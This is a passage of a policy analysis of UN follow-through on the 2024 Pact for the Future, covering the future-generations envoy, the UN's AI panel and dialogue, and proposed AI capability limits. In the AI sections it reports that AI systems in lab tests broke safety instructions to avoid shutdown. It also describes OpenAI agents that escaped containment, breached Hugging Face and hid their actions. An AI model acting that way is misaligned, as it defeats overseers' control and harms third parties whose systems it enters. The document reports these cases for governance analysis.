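The 2024 declaration has better follow-up than UNESCO's 1997 declaration but weaker commitments on survival. Leaders did not take up Guterres's proposal to build on the UNESCO articles on survival, although they do name existential risk as a danger in the Pact. It's hard to say how much was lost, since nobody has traced any government's policy to the 1997 wording. Still, the omission leaves campaigners on catastrophic risk with less to quote.

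Like UNESCO's members, leaders in 2024 avoided giving future people rights.

### The envoy who was weeks away

In the Declaration, leaders "take note" of Guterres's proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, a phrase that signals neither approval nor disapproval at the UN. Two weeks after the summit, Guy Ryder, the UN's policy chief, said Guterres intended to make the appointment "in the coming weeks" (Tilbury, *Future Generations in Global Governance*, 2026). By November commentators were discussing candidates, as in the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024). In March 2025 Guterres still planned to appoint someone later that year (UN Geneva, 2025).

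That June the budget committee refused to create the post, and the proposed 2026 budget left it out, according to the United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*. UN staff still finished the envoy's terms of reference and a budget proposal. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, another tracker entry, marks this milestone completed but lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's reforms and finances.

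The post was still on hold in August 2026, according to Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will almost certainly make the decision.

Shortage of money is a plausible reason, since the UN was cutting thousands of posts. But the School of International Futures (SOIF), which campaigns for the appointment, says philanthropic donors are willing to fund the envoy. If that is right, money can't be the whole explanation. Guterres would also have had to defend a new senior official while dismissing junior ones, after states had already turned him down. Unlike the similar proposal that failed after 2012, this one had the backing of a determined Secretary-General. More than 70 organisations also signed an open letter in support, but the envoy was still not appointed.

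It is also uncertain how much an envoy would achieve. Adam Day argues in the United Nations University article that an envoy could help states decide which UN mandates to cut by showing them the long-term costs, but accepts that an envoy could not make states more ambitious or directly influence the budget.

Counting the envoy as a failure slightly lowers the odds for future UN bodies. If the late panel on drug-resistant infections also counts as a failure, the rule of succession gives the next promised body a chance of success of (4 + 1)/(6 + 2), or about 63 per cent. But leaders never promised an envoy, so it is reasonable to leave that case out and keep the higher estimates.

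### Networks, friends and a European strategy

UN agencies are supposed to have a network of officials responsible for future generations. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31* gives a deadline of 30 June 2026, with a first meeting planned for early that year. Tilbury still called the network "incoming" in August. Jamaica and the Netherlands, whose diplomats led the talks on the Declaration, have convened a Group of Friends, an informal coalition of governments that want states to carry out the Declaration. Such groups keep a subject on the agenda with little effort, but they cannot commit anyone outside the group.

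The most substantial response so far is the European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (March 2026). In it, the Commission promises to keep checking its main proposals for effects on young people, to give officials more training in long-term planning, and to compile an index of fairness between generations. It will also publish a progress report in early 2028 to inform the EU's contribution to the UN's follow-up on the Declaration.

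The EU's strategy on intergenerational fairness has no legal force. A panel of European citizens had asked for an independent council on fairness between generations, but the European Commission left it out, according to the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026). The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, objects that the Commission relies largely on tools it already had.

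The UN Declaration probably had a modest influence on the strategy. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a commissioner for intergenerational fairness in July 2024, two months before the summit, so the Commission would probably have written a strategy of this kind anyway. The 2028 progress report is easier to credit to the Declaration, because the Commission explicitly tied it to the UN process. The review clause has therefore had a real effect, though so far it has only led the Commission to promise that report.

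Much of the strategy concerns the needs of people alive now, such as housing, jobs, pensions and care. The foundation distinguishes fairness between today's young and old from fairness between present and future people, and finds measures on both in the strategy. Politicians have an obvious reason to emphasise the young, who can vote or soon will.

National examples have a similar problem with dates. The School of International Futures lists these among others:

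- Kenya's constitution requires the country to share the burdens and benefits of public borrowing fairly between present and future generations, but it dates from 2010.
- Italy added future generations to its constitution in 2022.
- Canada titled its 2024 budget "Fairness for Every Generation", months before the summit.
- In Norway, 56 citizens met in 2025 to discuss how the country should use its wealth. Seven civil society organisations, rather than the government, started the project.
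- San Pedro Sula in Honduras adopted a plan for youth, peace and security in July 2025, following an earlier Security Council resolution and using a guide from the UN's development agency.

SOIF says the Declaration has "catalysed action in more than 100 countries". These examples don't support that claim, because three came before the Declaration and the other two have more obvious causes. But in SOIF's own survey, only two of 32 experts saw strong progress. Thirty of them rated awareness of the Declaration inside governments on a five-point scale, and none chose either of the top two ratings. The experts supported the Declaration, so their low ratings are fairly good evidence that most officials have not heard of it.

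At the July stocktake, a group of states described national uptake of the Declaration and efforts to bring future generations into the UN80 reforms. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, had pointed out in February that most of the Pact's commitments rest with member states (IISD, 2026). The UN's tracker covers only the UN's own tasks. Some governments asked for indicators and early preparation for the 2028 review, which will otherwise depend largely on what each government chooses to report. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) concludes that supporters are making "slow yet steady headway" on several of the Pact's main goals while money and political support for international organisations decline quickly.

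### Why the precedents may be too hopeful

A reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to a new one to base a prediction on. The obvious reference class for pledges on long-term risk is the UN promises made since 1997, but the best results from those promises were in HIV treatment, child survival and emergency aid, which all help people in immediate need.

Unlike people with HIV, people born in 2150 cannot organise. Today's voters do have an interest in preventing a catastrophe in the next few decades, because it would kill mostly people who are already alive, but that interest is spread thinly over everyone. Even after COVID-19, which affected nearly every voter, aid for health soon fell.

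Rarity makes it hard to tell whether prevention works. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that preparation would halve this. The chance of getting through the four years from the 2024 summit to the 2028 review without one is:

- 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent, without preparation
- 0.995⁴, or about 98 per cent, with it

Leaders would most likely see no catastrophe over those four years, whether or not they prepared. But if the catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, roughly what some projections gave for COVID-19, preparation would be worth about $1 trillion over that period (1.95 per cent of $50 trillion). Even a century without the catastrophe would be weak evidence that preparation had worked, since the chance of such a century is 37 per cent without preparation and 61 per cent with it.

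Catastrophic risk also has no yearly figure like the child death rate. Governments could instead count things like vaccine factories, food reserves or emergency drills. These counts would be much better than nothing, but a country can hold a drill every year and still be unprepared. The European index will measure fairness between generations rather than catastrophic risk.

A government that spends on prevention bears the cost immediately, while the benefit may come decades later and go mostly to other countries. The world missed the Hyogo Framework's main goal even though, in that case, most of the benefit went to the country that paid.

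### Why they may be too gloomy

Some useful steps cost little and don't need parliamentary approval. States can agree in advance who convenes whom in a crisis, or ask scientists to assess a neglected risk. The General Assembly has usually managed such tasks, as it did with the expert group on GDP. But states may still reject inexpensive steps, as they did when they removed the Emergency Platform from the text.

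Some pledges can succeed without every state taking part. A few willing countries can track asteroids or stockpile crop seeds for everyone, and a UN text may help their officials get funding. Relying on willing countries works less well for engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, where one careless or hostile government can endanger the rest.

A disaster can also lead governments to return to a forgotten declaration. They would act faster after the next catastrophe if they already had agreed wording and a plan, which is the best argument for adopting declarations that nobody expects to be carried out soon. But the 2024 texts contain little that governments could put into effect in an emergency, because they lack the protocols. Waiting for a disaster is also a poor strategy against existential risks, because governments may not survive to learn from it.

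The precedents seem to give about the right odds of meetings and reports, but to overestimate the odds that governments will change what they do. A 10 per cent chance that pledges on catastrophic risk will clearly change what states do seems more realistic than the roughly 33 per cent estimated for the next promised UN body.

### What each view predicts for 2028

Leaders will review the Pact in September 2028. The Assembly must hold a separate meeting on the Declaration during the session that starts that month. Leaders set no exact date for that meeting, so it could take place as late as September 2029.

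If the growth view is right, officials and judges should have started to use the Declaration by then. The best evidence would be new laws, rulings or agencies in at least five countries that had none before September 2024, with papers showing that the Declaration influenced them. Finding no such cases after four years would not refute the growth view, which allows 25 years, but it would make the hopeful comparison with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights less convincing.

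If the talk view is right, the Secretary-General's report will be full of strategies, networks and dialogues, and leaders will reaffirm their commitment to future generations. Researchers should look in budgets for new spending that began because of the Declaration. If a few dozen governments of different kinds could show such spending, the talk view would be wrong.

If the design view is right, the dated meetings and the report should happen, while the undated provisions on foresight and global shocks should make little progress. States can test this by agreeing on indicators and a deadline for Action 54 in 2027. The design view would gain support if work on Action 54 then sped up, and lose support if that work stalled anyway or if governments made just as much progress on provisions with no date or owner.

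If the power view is right, the European Union, Wales and Finland will probably continue what they were already doing, and few others will start. The permanent members of the Security Council will probably resist any arrangement that lets the Secretary-General act in a crisis without their consent. Agreed emergency protocols that gave the Secretary-General such authority would be strong evidence against this view, as would costly new preparations in countries that had no plans for them before 2024.

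The leaders' review has about a 90 per cent chance of taking place on time. The chance that an envoy for future generations will be in office by then is perhaps 30 per cent, because a new Secretary-General could accept private money for the post but would face the same reluctant states. Unless a major disaster comes first, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the Assembly will have agreed protocols for complex global shocks by then.

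## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

States kept two of the 2024 summit's promises on AI unusually fast. In the Global Digital Compact, the Pact's annex on technology, they agreed to set up a panel of scientists to assess AI and to hold regular meetings on how to govern it. By July 2026 the panel had published its first report and the first meeting had taken place. Neither the panel nor the meetings can impose rules on governments or companies.

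### From the Compact to a resolution

Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023, and the following year its members recommended both the panel and the meeting. After the summit, diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led "arduous" negotiations on the details, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). On 26 August 2025 member states adopted the result without a vote. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, they founded two bodies:

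- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (AI Panel) has 40 members with three-year terms. They publish one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and shorter "thematic briefs" whenever they think it necessary. They review existing research and may not prescribe policy.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (AI Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary.

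States barred both bodies from dealing with military AI, so autonomous weapons are outside their scope.

The Assembly could create both bodies by itself, unlike the panel on drug-resistant infections, which missed its deadline. This fits the pattern of 2005. Their creation also slightly improves the odds for the next promised UN body, from 71 to 75 per cent under the rule of succession, (5 + 1)/(6 + 2). This counts the late panel as a failure and the two AI bodies as one success, because they share a resolution.

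### How states chose the scientists

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres proposed 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men. The resolution required him to balance regions and disciplines, to exclude UN staff, and to pick no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

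The Assembly voted on the whole list in February 2026 because the United States requested a recorded vote. The list passed 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" a strategic technology. Ukraine supported the AI Panel but objected to its Russian member, alleging links to a state-owned bank.

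Six months earlier the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote, although its delegate demanded one on a different text that morning, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Either its objections had hardened since then or it hadn't thought the resolution worth opposing. The charge of regulation is hard to reconcile with the text, since neither body can make rules. But a respected scientific panel can make it awkward for a government to do nothing, and American officials may have had that in mind.

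### Who writes the rules, who pays and who approves

People often compare the AI Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as the United Nations University (2025) notes. A similar body for nature, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), followed in 2012. Governments have much more control over the IPCC and IPBES than over the AI Panel.

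| | AI Panel | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2025 | 1988 | 2012 |
| Who writes the rules of procedure | The scientists who lead it | All member governments | All member governments |
| Who chooses the topics | Its members, within a broad mandate | Governments, with experts | Governments, with experts |
| Who approves the summary | Its members | Governments | Governments |
| Length of a cycle | One year | Six to seven years | About three years |
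| Money | Existing UN resources and donors | Mostly voluntary contributions | Mostly voluntary contributions |

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Governments can remove information in the process, as they did in 2014 when they deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. But no government can easily disown a summary that its own delegates approved.

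In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes this as a balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the AI Panel runs and more influence over nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any such influence. States also could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the procedures.

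At the vote in February, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the members had not done enough of this by July. The critics, at Umeå University in Sweden, found no account of how members reach conclusions and no published declarations of interest. Declarations matter because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, by Oweke's count. Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the AI Panel. Their criticism comes from people who wanted the panel to exist, since Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed it.

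The resolution provides no new UN money, so Guterres's staff must support both bodies within existing resources. Donors may make voluntary contributions if these are made public. The AI Panel's first report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation built on a technology fortune. It says members could not have done their work without these donors, but does not state how much each gave. The work therefore depends on a few donors, as with the Peacebuilding Fund, although a panel that mostly meets online needs far less money.

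Governments also did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone, because UN agencies compete for AI work and funding. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies. The UN says that the secretariat's staff do not direct the science and that nobody at the UN has to approve the findings.

### The first report

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel had about three months to write a report for the Dialogue. In its preliminary report of 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

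Members warned that AI's abilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. They cited one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. (An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision.) They wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Companies and governments use more than 40 types of governance instruments, from laws to voluntary codes, but rarely measure whether these work.

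The members also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late if they wait until it is clear. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio as warning that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

Tucker and colleagues also criticised the substance. The report relies heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, even though it warns that developers assess their own systems. It also presents a "broad consensus" without showing where members disagreed, although documenting disagreement is part of their job. Both complaints are fair. But three months is very little time for 40 people to set out their disagreements in writing, so the annual report due in May 2027 will be a better test.

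Much of this information was already available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) had reviewed the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI five months earlier. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers. That series came out of a 2023 summit in Britain and would have continued without the AI Panel. Bengio leads both the series and the panel. The AI Panel therefore probably does less to advance scientific knowledge than to increase the number of governments that feel the findings are partly theirs. This may still matter a good deal to a country with no AI experts of its own.

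### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, ten days after the report came out, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not notice for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face said the intrusion had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but said it had found no sign of changes to its public models, according to Scientific American.

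The AI Panel made this the subject of its first thematic brief, which it released on 21 September as leaders gathered in New York. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), summarises the findings. Members concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

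Members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty about it reassuring. They suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, and pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as models to adapt.

The AI Panel could hardly have published this brief so quickly under the climate panel's rules, which would have required governments to approve a text critical of a leading American company. The United States had already voted against the Panel's membership. But publishing quickly also meant less checking, since thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke points out, and members released this one before the UN had edited it.

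A later brief, in November, covered what developing countries need to benefit from AI. It said that countries do not have to build the most advanced models themselves, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. China had asked the new members in February to treat this subject as a "core issue", and developing countries care about it more than any other. The choice of subject was useful, and it was also shrewd because the AI Panel will need those countries' votes at the 2027 review.

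### Yearly reports on a technology that changes monthly

The doubling time in the preliminary report gives a rough idea of how quickly an assessment goes out of date. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows by these amounts between one report and the next:

- Ten months, the gap between the AI Panel's first two reports: 2^(10/7) to 2^(10/4), or about 3 to 6 times.
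- Three years, an IPBES cycle: 2^(36/7) to 2^(36/4), or about 35 to 510 times.
- Six years, a short IPCC cycle: 2^(72/7) to 2^(72/4), or about 1,250 to 260,000 times.

The last figures show that a climate-style reporting cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI, and that even a yearly one is slow. They are not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

Thematic briefs help because they can come out quickly, as this one did, ten weeks after the breach. Governments will take longer to respond together. They will first discuss the brief at the next Dialogue, ten months after the breach, and can first act on it through the Compact's review, at 14 months. If the same trend continues, agents will by then handle tasks 4 to 11 times as long as those of July 2026. Individual governments can act sooner, so the AI Panel can probably have influence most quickly through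 them.

### The first Dialogue

The AI Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, with over 60 ministers among more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that the Estonian, Rein Tammsaar, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

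The dialogue produced no negotiated text, and the resolution had not asked for one. The co-chairs' summary came out in September and listed four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In short, AI has great promise as well as risks; countries have very unequal means to develop and use it; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and nobody can govern AI alone. Probably no government would object to any of these, except perhaps to the UN's role in the last.

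*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that consultations before the dialogue drew over 1,500 written submissions, in which governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At the dialogue, a White House adviser spoke for the United States about adoption and economic growth. The United States and China can also pursue their aims elsewhere. Later that month in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, and a separate American initiative on AI supply chains already had 24 signatories.

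Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among AI policy specialists two weeks after Geneva. Several were fairly positive, and more than one thought the Dialogue was the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract and its future unclear.

### Twenty years of the Internet Governance Forum

The UN has run a similar meeting on the internet since 2006. At the World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis in November 2005, governments could not settle a dispute over the United States' special role in overseeing domain names, the internet's system of addresses. So they asked the Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners could talk but would have no power to make decisions.

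The Forum has met every year since, funded mainly by donors and host countries, and people in well over 100 countries and regions have set up forums modelled on it. The Assembly renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. On 17 December 2025, the Assembly made it permanent in the outcome document of a 20-year review, which member states adopted by consensus.

The Forum's effect on policy is much harder to find. The dispute over domain names ended in 2016, when the United States gave up its oversight role. ICANN, the private organisation that manages domain names, supplied the plan, and the US government made the decision. Years of argument at the Forum may have helped make the change acceptable. Defenders mostly credit the Forum with contacts, training and early discussion of new problems. These benefits are real but leave few traces in laws, so neither supporters nor sceptics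 can prove much.

The AI Dialogue has two advantages over the Internet Governance Forum: it receives a scientific report every year, and its next co-chairs have to seek an agreed text. But seeking a text also has a disadvantage. Governments have shown at the High-level Political Forum that negotiating one every year can become an end in itself.

### Where the two bodies stand on the four tests

The AI Panel and the AI Dialogue both exist, so they pass the first test of follow-through, and so far they also pass the second. The AI Panel has met its deadlines and used its freedom to write briefs, though it still has to show how it protects its independence. The Dialogue has let people talk, as states designed it to do.

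There is no evidence yet on the third test, since nobody has traced a law, a budget or a company's safety practice to either body. That is unsurprising after five months. It will be easy to credit them with some changes they did not cause. If governments introduce compulsory reporting of AI incidents in 2027, for instance, the breach itself will be a more likely cause than the brief about it, and California already has public reporting rules.

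The climate panel is a sobering comparison on the fourth test. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about the climate convention two years later, and few people doubt its scientific authority. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half, though they might have risen further without the panel.

### What to watch in 2027

The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Understandings about priorities would be much weaker than the limits on AI that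 some people want.

The review will also affect whether the two bodies continue. Under the resolution, the Dialogue meets annually, alternating between Geneva and New York, with no end date. But the resolution names the UN events that will host the Dialogue only for 2026 and 2027, and says that the Assembly "may" decide at the review whether to continue both bodies' terms. Some specialists in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise took this to mean that the Dialogue can meet only once more, while the scientists' terms run to February 2029. The wording falls between a clear expiry date and an ordinary review clause, so if states fail to agree, supporters can argue that "annually" still stands, and opponents that the mandate has run out.

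| View | What it expects by the end of 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | The common understandings draw on the AI Panel's findings, and a few governments cite them in laws or testing rules | No use outside the UN by the time members' terms end in 2029 |
| Talk | High attendance and a text much like the Geneva summary | New rules or budgets in several countries that officials trace to either body |
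| Design | The AI Panel, which has clear yearly tasks, influences policy more than the Dialogue does | Published procedures and steady funding make no difference to how much governments use its reports |
| Power | Both bodies continue without new powers, and large states push back against findings that trouble them | The United States or China changes its own AI rules because of the AI Panel's work |

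Attempts to give governments control over the AI Panel's reports would be particularly informative. Developing countries wanted more influence in 2025, and the brief on OpenAI has given the United States a reason to want more too. If such an attempt succeeded, it would support the power view, though government control might also make governments take the reports more seriously.

The AI Panel has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the review and the Dialogue about 85 per cent, because states rarely close a UN body and both cost little. The chance of agreement on common understandings by the end of September 2027 is lower, perhaps 65 per cent, even counting a text adopted by vote. The United States has recently broken consensus on health, development and the AI Panel itself. There is about a 10 per cent chance that the text will commit governments to anything outsiders could check, apart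 from meetings and reports.

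## Possible global commitments on limiting AI risks

By late 2026, officials, scientists and AI companies had proposed commitments that go well beyond the "common understandings" planned for 2027. They range from accident reporting to limits on how capable AI systems may become.

### Common standards and red lines

Guterres called for "common baselines" for frontier systems (the most capable AI models) and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks when he opened the first AI Dialogue in July (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He did not say what the baselines should contain or who would do the verifying. He also wanted humans to make every high-stakes decision in courts, health care and policing, and proposed that companies pledge to test any system that children can access. His most precise request, that renewable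 energy should power every data centre by 2030, had little to do with safety.

Others want governments to agree on outright bans, often called red lines. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. The group's suggestions included bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on AI systems that copy themselves without human permission.

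Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The four guardrails it proposes include quick reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts.

### Limits proposed by the companies

Some of the strongest calls for restraint come from inside the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. A company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

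In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty for a breach would be.

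OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is (2 × 4 × 4 × 8)^(1/4), or 4. A better model has a lower score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the independent evaluator METR who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to computing power, because companies keep getting better results from the same computers.

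In Anthropic's reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in limits based on this one. The measure misses much of what makes models capable, because developers take it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game, and a limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

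*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) gives a rough estimate of how much progress such a limit would leave out. Among open-weight models, which anyone can run, capability at the same perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a cap (1 ÷ 0.52). The cap might slow progress less than that, since companies would put more effort into whatever it left free. The Millennium Development Goals seem to have had a similar effect on schools, where governments favoured the primary enrolment that the targets measured.

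The companies are at least giving something up. Both have published figures that help competitors, and OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September and that this hurt its competitive position. These actions are better evidence of willingness than most governments give before a summit. A company would give stronger evidence by accepting a specific limit that it expected to reach soon.

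### The decision on autonomous weapons

Governments have made the most progress on limiting autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. The AI Dialogue is not allowed to discuss them, so the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members agreed in Geneva to hold talks on new rules within two years.

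Around 100 countries wanted the new rules on "killer robots" to be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement to hold talks leaves the question open. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block the result.

A deadline is progress after more than ten years of talks, but Guterres had asked in 2023 for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. In 2005, world leaders also set a deadline for a terrorism convention, and states still haven't agreed on one. Some observers would rather start a new process without the consensus rule. Campaigners and supportive governments did this for landmines in the 1990s and for cluster bombs a decade later. They got a binding treaty both times, but the United States,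 Russia and China joined neither. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have perhaps a 10 per cent chance of adopting binding rules on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028.

### How earlier company pledges fared

AI companies have made non-binding promises to governments before. Seven companies accepted eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined a year later. The commitments included testing models before release and preventing the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

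In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score the 16 companies that made the commitments. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, so they probably did better than these scores suggest, but outsiders cannot check, which is a weakness of the pledge.

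At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In these, each company would state which risks it considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework. Three of those 12 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had done so before the summit, so the pledge could have led to at most nine of the frameworks.

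The frameworks themselves were thin. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The standard was demanding for documents with few precedents. It is simpler to check whether companies did what they said. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, which the company denied.

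The pledges did have one effect that the growth view would predict, which was to influence later law. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models asks for something similar. Few of the UN texts since 1997 led to legislation that quickly. Legislators might have acted without the Seoul summit, but they would have had fewer frameworks to copy.

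### Whether UN precedents carry over

The small number of AI developers should help, as the small number of producers did with leaded petrol. At the Dialogue's session on safety, Costa Rica's representative said that institutions in the United States had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those elsewhere 13, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. By that count, the two countries produced 88 per cent of the models (94 of 107), so an agreement between them would matter more than one among the other 191 UN members. But an agreement without the United States would not cover more than half of these models.

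Unlike most long-term risks, AI risk also has a constituency, which includes people who build the systems. Interest in AI risk could fade, as interest in pandemics did, although new AI incidents keep reviving it. AI's capabilities also change measurably every few months, unlike the chance of a volcanic winter. Measuring them would show whether companies were keeping to a limit on capability, but not how close the world was to a disaster.

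Rivalry is the biggest difference that makes limits on AI harder to keep than earlier pledges. A donor that misses the aid target only keeps its money, but a country or company that secretly broke a limit on AI might gain a lasting military or commercial lead. In Downs and colleagues' model of treaties, the temptation to cheat grows quickly as an agreement demands more. The United States has so far avoided binding rules even at home. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but access is voluntary and the order expressly rejects mandatory licensing.

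The companies are also not members of the UN, so an Assembly text can reach them only through governments. The World Health Organization's 1981 code on marketing baby formula is similar, in that it is non-binding but aimed at private companies. The United States cast the only vote against it. By 2024 about three quarters of countries had put at least part of the code into law, but only about one in six had adopted most of it. That is a respectable result after 43 years, but commitments on AI would need to be adopted much faster.

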